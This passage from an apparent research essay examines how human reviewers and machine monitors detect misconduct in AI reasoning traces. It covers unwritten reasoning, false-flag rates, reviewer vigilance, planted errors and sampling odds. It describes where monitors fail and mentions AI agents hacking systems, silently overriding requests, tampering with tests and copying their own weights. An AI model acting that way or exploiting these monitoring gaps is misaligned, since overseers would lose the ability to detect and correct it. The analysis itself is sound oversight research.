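Omissions also occur with ordinary requests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an alternate history where Woodrow Wilson is "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 attempts, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. Nothing in its reasoning showed that it was overriding the request, so a reader could see from the output that something had gone wrong but could not have predicted it from the trace.

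Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers UK AISI's December tests of models solving mathematics problems with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take strong contest students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The tests show that a model can now do a substantial piece of thinking that no reader could inspect, though they do not show that the model hides plans of that complexity.

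OpenAI found that better base models and some architectural changes improve this unwritten reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its trace contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described such control as low across frontier models. By December, according to 凤凰网, UK AISI found recent models better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In the technical report on those tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the team expected.

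Traces should be most complete when a model cannot do the task without them. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do unseen, argues that a model that can do little of this has to put its reasoning about a demanding task into the trace. This would help readers catch serious misconduct, which often takes planning. But it would help less as models become able to do more computation unseen, and the paper also says that methods for reading a model's internal workings are not ready to replace the trace. Difficulty may also be a poor guide to which traces to trust. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that how often a model's steps make no difference to the answer depends more on the model's family than on difficulty.

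Readers can also be misled in the other direction, by finding errors that didn't make the answer wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested specially trained models on grade-school mathematics. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Other models, trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems, correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds without ever producing a valid trace. These models were unusual, but they show that a reader who is right to reject the reasoning can still be wrong to reject the answer.

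A reader can catch misconduct only if it leaves some sign in the trace, which limits the detection rate. Suppose that half of all cases leave a sign and a reader catches 70% of those, or 35% of all cases. Training that raised the reader's hit rate to 90% would bring the total to 45%. If the model instead left signs in 80% of cases, the reader would catch 56% of all cases at the original 70% hit rate. Experiments with planted errors cannot measure this limit, because the researchers put every error into the text.

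### Which parts of the automation comparison survive

The classic vigilance decrement probably applies least to reading traces, because a reader can stop, rest and go back. Long sessions may still make readers worse at finding errors, but there is little reason to expect their performance to fall sharply in the first half hour.

The effect of rarity is much more likely to carry over to reading traces, because it appeared even when people set their own pace. Errors were common in all of the closer comparisons. Half of the proofs had clear mistakes, and every medical paper had nine major errors, about 70% of which reviewers still missed. Any loss from rarity would add to the share of errors missed.

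A good track record should also make trace readers less careful, especially if they have other work to do. Automation displays look nothing like a trace, but research on them is a better basis for this prediction than peer review, which offers little guidance because reviewers rarely judge hundreds of papers by one author who is nearly always right. A reader who trusts the model can also go wrong by reading the whole trace attentively to understand it without seriously asking whether it is true.

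It is plausible, but almost untested, that people who stop solving problems gradually become worse at checking them, since checking may take the same understanding as solving. The students' results show how much a lack of skill can impair checking. The closest evidence on lost practice is the *BMJ* training trial, which ASAPbio summarises as finding that trained reviewers caught more major errors at first but showed no apparent benefit six months later. The benefits of a short course may fade much faster than skills built up over years of work. Researchers could test the effect of lost practice directly by giving flawed proofs to mathematicians who have moved into administration and to colleagues of the same age who still do research.

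## What is left for the human when another AI reads first?

The reviewers, students and mathematicians in those studies all started with the text. At a large AI developer, a person who checks traces usually starts with a flag from a machine monitor. The monitor saves the person a lot of reading, but it also determines which traces they see.

### Why machines read first

Agents can write more than people could read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts that included their raw reasoning, often millions of tokens each. If the average was one million, someone reading at an ordinary pace for 2,000 hours a year would need about 34 years to finish. METR instead spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read them. By the final visit, its limit was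 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process the whole set in just over three minutes at that average length. The investigators were still unsure whether the models' account was accurate, and they could not have read all the transcripts themselves to find out.

OpenAI runs several automated checks on its own internal traffic before a person gets involved. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers. The lowest is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations rather than in its text. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by the human response. OpenAI also paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*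 (2026). It then added monitoring of whole trajectories (everything an agent does during a task) before restoring limited access.

OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' agents. Its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the monitor reviews reasoning and actions after the fact and can stop a conversation. A flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. The customer can look up the alert, which gives at most a category of concern and no transcript. Someone then has to judge the flag by comparing the agent's actions with the work the customer intended. They can't see the reasoning that the monitor read, because OpenAI does not show customers raw traces. The action may also be complete by then.

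The same guide warns that the monitor can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Anthropic, by contrast, has replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code with an automated check, citing the experiment in which testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

### A hundred false flags for every true one

Suppose that one trace in 10,000 contains misconduct, and that a monitor flags 90% of the bad traces and 1% of the sound ones. Out of a million traces, 100 are bad and 999,900 are sound.

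Bad traces flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

Sound traces flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

False flags for each true one: 9,999 ÷ 90 ≈ 111

This monitor is right about 99% of all traces, yet 99% of its flags are wrong. It would have to flag no more than about one sound trace in 11,000 for half of its flags to be right. These figures are hypothetical, and real ones are hard to find. UK AISI says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

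Even so, the monitor saves people a lot of work. At ten minutes per trace, they would need about 167,000 hours to read all million traces, but only about 1,700 to read the flagged ones. The share of bad traces among those they read also rises from 0.01% to 0.9%.

That is still very low, close to the rarest condition in the picture searches by Wolfe and colleagues, where people missed 30% of the tools. If reviewers missed the same share of the bad traces the monitor flagged, they would let 27 through, nearly three times as many as the monitor missed. Together, the monitor and the reviewers would catch 63 of the 100.

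The reviewers would raise false alarms too. In the moral reasoning experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported an error in 15.5% of sound traces. At that rate, reviewers would uphold about 1,550 of the 9,999 false flags along with the 63 true ones, and only about one upheld flag in 26 would be right. Trained staff may do better than crowd workers, but they would also face harder cases, because the monitor has already removed most of the traces that look innocent and the sound ones that remain tend to resemble misconduct. A reviewer's opinion of the text is therefore a weak basis for accusing a model of misconduct, and a developer would want other evidence, such as a record of what the agent did.

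### Adding a second monitor

A developer can have a second monitor check each flag before a person sees it. Suppose the second monitor upholds 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. People would then review 81 bad traces and about 500 sound ones.

Alternatively, both monitors could read every trace, and people could review whatever either one flags. If the second monitor is as good as the first and they make their mistakes independently, this catches nearly all the misconduct but doubles the number of false flags.

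| Arrangement | Flags sent to people, per million traces | Bad traces among them, of 100 | False flags for each true one | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,089 | 90 | 111 | 1,680 hours |
| A second monitor must confirm each flag | 581 | 81 | 6 | 97 hours |
| Either of two monitors can flag a trace | 19,997 | 99 | 201 | 3,330 hours |

The confirming monitor discards nine bad traces that people would otherwise have received, but it may also help them catch a larger share of the rest. About one flag in seven is now true, and in the picture searches people missed only 16% of tools when one picture in ten contained one. At that miss rate, reviewers would catch 68 of the 81 remaining bad traces, five more than when the monitor sent them 90. This estimate depends on miss rates borrowed from a very different task. If rarity had no effect on trace reviewers,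 the confirming monitor could only lower the number of bad traces caught.

The second monitor also needs to make different mistakes from the first. If both are similar models that read the same text, the second may wrongly flag the same passages. If it upheld every true flag and half of the false ones, people would still get 56 false flags for each true one. Litvak's AI peer reviewers had a related problem, since all 11 missed the same seven errors.

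Each extra confirmation step misses some misconduct. If four layers each passed on 90% of the bad traces they received, only about 66 of every 100 bad traces would reach a person, who might then miss some of those.

Ranking flags by seriousness might shorten the queue without discarding anything, but AI models may not agree on what is serious. Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of details in medical consultations. Their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another pair of models, given a written guide to the grades, scored 0.66. The two pairs graded different sets of details, so the guide may not explain all of the difference.

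### What false alarms do to people

Psychologists have long worried that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore the true ones, which they call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), using alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. Reviewers who did this with the flags in the example would look into about one in 112 and probably find one bad trace or none, though extrapolating that far would be rash. An employer can require reviewers to open every flagged trace, but it is much harder to make them read the hundredth as if it might be bad.

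The effect does not always appear. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft might get too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond more slowly, and there was no evidence that they ignored true ones. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, because they were watching the traffic themselves. This is only mildly reassuring for trace review, because more than half of the controllers' alerts were true and the controllers had their own view of the aircraft. A trace reviewer may know nothing about an agent's work until a flag arrives.

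*Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) distinguishes two ways people depend on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed events to reduce reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid that missed failures seemed to reduce only the students' reliance on it. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and it hurt their overall performance more.

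Relying less on an alarm may help people catch errors. A pilot who stops trusting an alarm's silence can check the instruments more often and might notice what the alarm missed. A trace reviewer who stops trusting the monitor would have to read unflagged traces, but checking false flags has already used up the time for that.

False alarms also put pressure on the developer. OpenAI's guide says there is no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped, so a customer can lose an agent's unfinished work to a false alarm. Customers will complain about these interruptions but rarely about misconduct that nobody noticed. A developer that responds to complaints will therefore tend to reduce false alarms by making its monitor require stronger evidence, which causes it to miss more misconduct.

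### Relying on silence

Pilots can check their gauges when an alarm is silent, so relying on the alarm is partly their choice. The students in Skitka's flight simulation had the gauges in front of them but still missed 41% of the events that their aid did not announce. A reviewer who receives only flagged traces doesn't have that choice, and will miss practically all of the misconduct that the monitor doesn't flag, however alert they are.

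By reading a random sample of unflagged traces, the developer could discover that the monitor misses something common, but would learn very little about rare misconduct. In the original example, the monitor passes 10 bad traces among about 990,000. A reader would need to go through about 99,000 of them to find one on average, which would take around 16,500 hours at ten minutes each.

The queue of flags does not reveal a failing monitor either. If the monitor's hit rate drops from 90% to 70%, the number of flags per million traces falls from 10,089 to 10,069, and nobody reading them would notice the difference. This is a practical worry because UK AISI reported in December 2026 that recent frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in several respects.

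OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one way the company measures how well its models behave. A fall in confirmed misconduct could therefore mean that the model is behaving better or that the monitor is missing more. To tell which, a developer needs cases where it already knows the right answer. Partly for this reason, OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, although neither can include a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of yet.

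### Do AI reviewers have human weaknesses?

An AI model can start each trace with no memory of earlier ones. It should therefore avoid the vigilance decrement and the complacency that comes from experience, since there is no obvious reason for it to do worse on the thousandth trace than on the first, or after a long run of sound ones.

An AI reviewer can still check too little if someone tells it that errors are rare. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short business briefs, drafted by another AI, against the company filings their figures came from. The filings were newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer could not have learned the right figures in training. Each brief had nine figures to check, and the prompt stated what checking and mistakes would cost.

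When the reviewer had the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. All of the harm came from checking less, since the reviewer compared figures with filings no less accurately than before. The same seems to happen with people who stop looking at a reliable machine's display.

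The resemblance is limited. Lijo tested one model and gave it explicit costs, so checking less was a sensible response to false information. The model also tended to check either nearly everything or nearly nothing, and switched close to the error rate at which checking stopped being worthwhile. A developer could fix this by correcting the prompt. People are harder to correct. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong advice. But the developer would need to know the true error rate to correct the prompt, and the monitor is supposed to help find out how common misconduct is in agents' traces. If a developer believed that misconduct was very rare and told the monitor so, it might check very little.

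Omissions are a harder problem. None of the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested flagged clinical notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones when judging one note at a time. The researchers tried different wording, voting across several judgments and automatic prompt optimisation. These changed how readily the judges flagged a note (their criterion, in signal detection terms) but hardly improved their ability to tell which notes had something missing (their sensitivity), which remained too weak to be useful.

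The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. A pipeline that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt that covered the whole procedure caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both had a d′ of about 1.2, so the single prompt caught more omissions mainly because it flagged notes more readily. Neither method could find an omission if the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else.

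This remedy needs an independent list of what the trace should contain. A monitor with a record of an agent's actions could check whether the trace accounts for each of them, but no record lists the motives the agent left out.

Fox and colleagues also found that settings chosen on their test notes did not carry over to real notes from commercial products, and the single prompt needed recalibrating. A monitor tuned on simulated attacks could likewise need recalibrating for real agents, which is a good reason to audit current traffic as well, as OpenAI does.

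People may not be good at finding what AI reviewers overlook. Fox and colleagues suggest that trouble with omissions may be specific to AI judges rather than common to all reviewers, but the physicians tested by Biro and colleagues and the crowd workers in the moral reasoning experiment also missed most omissions.

People and machines may miss omissions for different reasons. Human readers seem to fill in a missing step from their own knowledge. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test in which language models saw an original document beside an edited copy. The models were very good at finding inserted text and much worse at finding deletions. AbsenceBench attributes this to the way the models relate the pieces of text in front of them to one another, since a deletion leaves no text to relate. A person who was good at noticing omissions could make up for this weakness, but only by reading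 the traces that the monitor had passed as sound.

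## What helps readers keep finding errors?

Reviewers of flagged traces have to find a few real problems among many false alarms. A rest may help reviewers whose attention is lapsing, but it will do little for those who miss errors because errors are rare or because they trust the model. The best tests of remedies mostly used dots, letters and medical images. Researchers have tried two trace-reading tools on real AI reasoning, but neither study showed that people found more errors with the tool than without it.

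### Rest, rotation and feedback

According to Klein and Feltmate, in Mackworth's original experiments a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in detection, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The caller told the watchers to try harder, but since such urging had no effect on its own, the call probably helped by interrupting them. Klein and Feltmate also describe an early study in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

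Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested whether a change of task works as well as a rest. They had 266 students watch small ovals flash on a screen and press a key when one appeared slightly farther from the centre than usual. After nearly two minutes, some students rested for about the same length of time, some switched to looking for the letter O among Ds and backward Ds, and some carried on. All then did another minute of the original task. The table gives their average A′, a measure of sensitivity on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

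| Activity during the interruption | A′ before | A′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 |
| Looking for letters | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| More of the same task | 0.908 | 0.883 |

Sensitivity fell as much in the students who switched tasks as in those who continued with the same one, although the responses of those who switched slowed only about half as much. The differences are small, and A′, the measure of sensitivity, can fall just because people become more cautious. Still, moving reviewers from reading traces to approving an agent's commands may not give them a rest.

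The best length for a break is less clear. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they improved performance on clerical and creative tasks but not on cognitively demanding ones, and that longer breaks helped more. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' shifts, recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work. It also cites two studies in which a break improved attention only for the first half hour afterward. Checking a proof or an agent's plan is demanding work, so reviewers probably need breaks longer than a few minutes, several times a day. They may gain less from scheduled breaks than Mackworth's watchers did, because they can already pause when they like.

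Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested feedback with 595 students in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. The students looked for a zero among Ds and backward Ds for nine minutes, with a ten-second pause after each of five blocks. During the pause, about half of them saw an accuracy score for the block they had just finished. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without the score and by 0.03 with it, or by about 0.7 and 0.1 over the whole task.

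Robison and colleagues see the benefit of feedback as a problem for the theory that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource, because seeing an accuracy score can't replenish that resource. Helton and Russell thought their results supported the theory. For an employer, it may not matter who is right, since rest and feedback can both help.

Feedback probably works partly by motivating people, since even false feedback helped in some earlier experiments. Robison and colleagues list four studies in which feedback did not help. When it does help, the benefit can last after the feedback stops. Soldiers who received feedback while training to spot improvised bombs did better than others on a later test without feedback, although their detection still declined during the test.

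None of these experiments used AI reasoning. In the closest one, by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more of an agent's defects after seeing how well they had done, although practice may also have helped. To give trace reviewers accurate feedback, a developer needs some traces whose flaws it already knows.

### Planting errors

A simple way to get such traces is to plant errors in existing ones. Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then gives screeners feedback on whether they caught the fake. This also makes weapons seem less rare. In trace review, planted errors would also keep the model from looking consistently reliable. People in the 1993 flight simulation monitored the automation least well when it seemed consistently reliable.

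Planting errors adds reading time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 traces are flawed, and a developer adds 100 more with planted errors. The share of flawed traces rises from 1% to 10%. If trace readers missed 30% of flawed traces at the lower rate and 16% at the higher one, like people in the picture searches by Wolfe and colleagues, they would catch 8.4 of the 10 traces with real errors instead of 7. At ten minutes per trace, the planted ones would take about 17 hours to read, or 12 hours for each extra real error caught. That is a good use of time, because the first seven took about 24 hours each. Raising the share to 50% would take 980 planted traces and nearly double the original reading time.

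This calculation leaves out false alarms, which usually increase when people become more willing to report a target. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show this trade-off in a field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They recruited 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images, and asked them whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous.

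The app gave users feedback on a third of the images, for which it already had correct labels. The rest represented the images that a customer wants labelled, and 20% of those showed blasts. Among the feedback images, 20% showed blasts for some users and 50% for others. The higher rate raised the share of blasts across all the images from 20% to only 30%.

Users with 20% blasts in their feedback missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. Users with balanced feedback missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so their errors fell much more evenly between the two kinds.

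Balanced feedback can help readers find more errors, but it can also cause more false alarms. For example, a labeller might miss 37.5% of blasts and wrongly flag 12.5% of healthy cells. If balanced feedback makes the criterion (c) neutral without changing sensitivity, both error rates become about 23%. In 1,000 images, 200 of which show blasts, the labeller then finds 29 more blasts and raises 85 more false alarms, or about three for each extra blast. If only 10 of the 1,000 images showed blasts, the same shift would cause about 73 false alarms for each extra blast. That many false alarms might be acceptable for catching serious misconduct by an AI agent but not for catching ordinary mistakes.

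Epping and colleagues got better results by combining several people's judgments. Some users gave a probability that the cell was a blast instead of answering yes or no. The researchers corrected each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers for each image, and then corrected the averages. They worked out both corrections from the images with known labels. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the final labels missed about 9% of blasts and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Majority votes among nine people who answered yes or no missed 28% of blasts.

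The second correction works because the averages were consistently too low. In one example, when the average probability was between 29% and 43%, about three quarters of the images showed blasts. The method would take a lot of labor for long traces, since nine people would spend about nine hours in total reading one 20,000-token trace.

Simple majority votes can even increase the share of errors missed. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10% of the images showed blasts, and individual students missed 51% of those images. Majority votes among seven students missed more, because each student was slightly more likely to miss a blast than to find it. The same could happen with omissions in reasoning traces. The table applies a majority vote among three readers to the hit rates and false-alarm rate from the moral reasoning experiment by Park and colleagues, assuming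 that readers are equally good and judge independently.

| Kind of trace | Flagged by one reader | Flagged by at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69% | 77% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 74% |
| Omission | 39% | 34% |
| Sound | 16% | 6% |

The vote more than halves false alarms and catches more contradictions and invented details, but it misses more omissions, which readers already find hardest to notice.

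It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI reasoning, because a labeller can judge a picture of a cell at a glance, while a trace reader has to follow an argument. Planted errors also have to resemble natural ones, or readers will learn to spot the fakes. In real work, reviewers need to learn immediately that an error was planted, so that nobody responds to misconduct that never happened.

### Making people think first

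Planted errors make people expect mistakes, but readers who expect mistakes can still accept a persuasive answer. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people stop and think before they can accept the AI's suggestion. An interface might require them to give their own answer first, complete a checklist, or wait for a timer.

Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these measures in a 2021 study of about 200 online workers. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, people performed better with these measures than with ordinary explanations when a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions. But the workers disliked the measures, and those who benefited most were already inclined to think hard, so cognitive forcing may give the least help to the people who most need it.

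Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the same article, expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate this kind of friction more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. If he is right, cognitive forcing is more practical for paid trace reviewers than for ordinary users.

The workers in that study judged an AI's suggestions rather than its reasoning traces. Two experiments with written AI reasoning or answers suggest that committing to a view first is not enough. People in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment and the freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues all stated a view before seeing the AI's, but the AI's text still led some of them towards wrong answers. Neither experiment had a group that skipped this step, so they don't show whether people would have done worse without it.

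Answering first is also impractical when the problem is too hard for the reader or takes longer to solve than the trace takes to read. Someone reviewing an agent for misconduct could instead list the files the agent needs, the permissions it should use and the results it should report before opening the trace, and then compare the trace with the list. This might especially help with finding omissions, since the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested found more of them after first listing what a clinical note should contain.

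Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose prompting reviewers in high-stakes approvals to say what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. Their paper does not test this idea. Reviewers who see the same question fifty times a day may start answering it as automatically as they approve commands.

### Tools that map the trace

Other remedies make the text itself easier to check. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that uses a second AI model to divide a reasoning trace into phases, such as a first attempt and later checks, and summarise each one. Readers see the phases as boxes or a timeline and can click through to the original text.

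Eighteen people read DeepSeek-R1's traces for three problems, using both displays and plain text. They summarised the model's strategy better with the displays (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with plain text (1). The boxes also reduced their median workload from 20.5 to 12.5 on a 100-point scale. People did not finish significantly faster with either display, but 17 of the 18 preferred one of the displays to plain text.

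The tool did not help people judge whether the model's answer was right. They were correct in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to show much difference. One asked how many clips Natalia sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. The study shows that the tool makes a trace's structure easier to understand, but not that it helps people find more errors.

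A map could even hide errors. In a pilot study, one expert described reading the summaries first and leaving the other boxes closed. If the second model's summary leaves out a false step, a reader who does this will miss it unless they open the original text.

### Tools that mark errors

*When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspected errors in red. The tool divides a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against web searches and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. Red lines show which later steps depend on a faulty one.

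In one example, a mathematics student used ReasonDiag to check a 97-step calculation. She selected the final answer, which the tool had marked as depending on an error, and followed the red lines back to a subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but had not reduced the digit there. A reader of the plain text would have had to search through the 97 steps to find that mistake.

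The tool's developers tested it on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it marked 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its marks were correct. When GPT-5 was simply asked to judge each sentence, it marked 66% of the errors, and 43% of its marks were correct.

ReasonDiag makes so many wrong marks partly because it is designed to mark a factual claim if the evidence is missing or contradictory, and a logical step if it relies on even a minor unstated assumption. This could help people notice omissions, which they seldom do unaided. But many of those assumptions will be harmless, and the reader has to decide which ones matter.

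Suppose a trace has 90 checkable sentences and 10 errors. At these rates, ReasonDiag would mark about 26 sentences, 8 of which would contain errors. A reader who checked only those 26 could save a lot of time but would miss the other 2 errors, however carefully they read.

Highlighting suspected errors could bring back automation bias, because readers may treat unmarked text as safe. Students in Skitka's flight simulation similarly took the lack of an alert from their aid to mean that nothing was wrong.

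How much harm this does depends on how people use the marks. Suppose readers find 69% of errors on their own, as they did for contradictions in the moral reasoning experiment, and recognise 90% of the errors the tool marks. If they read the unmarked text as carefully as before, they will find about 86% of all errors. If they skip it, they will find 72%, so most of the benefit disappears. If they skip it and wrong marks also make them dismiss some correct ones, so that they recognise only 80% of the marked errors, they will find 64%, which is fewer than without the tool.

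Sixteen people used ReasonDiag, which marks likely errors in reasoning traces, on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. They all had the tool, so their ratings can't show whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text. A better test would give people the same traces with and without marks, and count separately the errors that the tool missed. If people with marks found fewer of those errors, that would suggest the marks had caused automation bias.

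Readers could reduce the risk by reading the trace once without highlights, then turning them on. This combines highlighting with cognitive forcing but loses most of the time that highlighting saves, so it suits a short, important trace better than a long queue of flags.

The lines connecting steps can also mislead reviewers looking for misconduct. They show which earlier statements a conclusion logically depends on, but Levy and colleagues found that the sentences that influenced what a model wrote next can be quite different.

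### Comprehension audits

Marks and maps help with a single trace, but they don't prevent people from gradually losing their understanding of work they have delegated to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes regular oral examinations at AI developers to deal with this.

An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or engineering and call in the people responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would explain its design, how it behaves and how it can fail, without using AI to produce their answers. For each important part, at least one person would have to show adequate understanding. If nobody could, the developer would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone could.

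Auditors would check only a sample. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen audits is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 9 audits give at least a 90% chance of finding a failure. The same chance takes 45 audits at a 5% rate and about 230 at 1%. A small programme could therefore discover a widespread loss of understanding but would probably miss an isolated one.

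Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data on code review in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. However, regular contributors were typically submitting almost three times as much code, so the total number of comments may have stayed about the same.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI developer, and Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot without binding penalties. The best evidence for the audits is indirect. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The prospect of an audit might have a similar effect.

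The audits would test whether people understand their own projects, but an engineer could explain a training system perfectly and still overlook a false step in an agent's reasoning. An auditor could adapt the method by asking reviewers to explain a trace they had recently approved, including why the agent needed each of its riskier actions. That would expose a reviewer who had approved the trace without reading it, though perhaps not one who had read it and been persuaded by it.

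### Tracking reviewers' behaviour

Mitchell and colleagues suggest continuously monitoring reviewers for signs of fading attention. An employer could record whether reviewers spend less time on each review, overrule the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The employer could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research but do not test whether these signs predict missed errors in AI work.

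Reading time and override rates seem to be unreliable signs of how well a reviewer is finding errors. Reading time did not distinguish the mathematicians from the students in Inglis and Alcock's proof experiment. A reviewer might also overrule an agent less often because the agent has improved.

Planted errors are more informative because they show whether a reviewer catches a known problem, but a single miss is weak evidence of poor reviewing. A reviewer who normally finds 70% of planted errors will miss at least one out of three about two thirds of the time, so a policy of retraining after every miss would soon apply to nearly every reviewer.

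Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to improve their numbers rather than read more carefully. For example, they could leave a trace open while doing something else if their employer measures time per trace, or reject a few sound traces each day if it counts disagreements.

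## How much should a safety argument or a law count on a human reader?

An employer can plant errors in reasoning traces to measure what share its reviewers catch. A safety argument (a reasoned case that an AI system is safe enough to use) needs an estimate of the chance that someone will catch the system if it misbehaves. That chance is usually much lower than the share of planted errors caught, because reviewers can catch misconduct only in traces they open, and only if the trace shows it.

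### Catching one bad episode

Suppose that an agent misbehaves once. The chance that a person catches it is a product:

share of traces read × chance that the trace shows the problem × reader's hit rate

If reviewers read a random 1% of traces, 70% of bad episodes leave a visible sign, and reviewers notice 60% of the signs in front of them, the chance is

0.01 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.0042, or 0.42%

The 60% is in line with how often single readers noticed the more obvious planted errors in moral reasoning. The 70% is a guess.

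Better reviewers hardly help at this level of sampling. A hit rate of 90% would raise the chance of catching a problem to 0.63%, while reading twice as many traces would raise it to 0.84%. A machine monitor can help far more by choosing which traces people read. If it sent them 90% of the traces that show a problem, the chance would be about 38%, as long as false flags did not lower the reviewers' hit rate.

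Repeated misconduct is easier to catch. If the agent does the same thing 500 times, and each episode is independent of the others, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0042)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

| Number of bad episodes | 1% of traces read | 10% read | All read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42% | 4.2% | 42% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 35% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 34% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

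Reading a sample of traces is therefore suited to catching repeated misbehavior, such as tampering with tests, where one instance does little harm and the developer can fix the problem after finding it. Even then, reviewers who read 1% of traces would first catch the behavior after about 238 episodes on average. Sampling is nearly useless against an act that an agent needs to commit only once, such as copying its own parameters to an outside server. Reviewers would miss such an act more than half the time even if they read every trace.

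The 88% is also optimistic, because the episodes may not be independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that this kind of misconduct always leaves a sign and a 30% chance that it never does. The chance of catching it within 500 episodes falls to about 67%. If there is also only a 60% chance that reviewers can recognise this kind of misconduct at all, the chance of catching it falls to about 42%, and more episodes would hardly raise it.

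### Adding a second reader

An obvious remedy is to have two people read each trace. If each misses 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 16%. But some errors are hard for everyone, so readers tend to miss the same ones. If m is each reader's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

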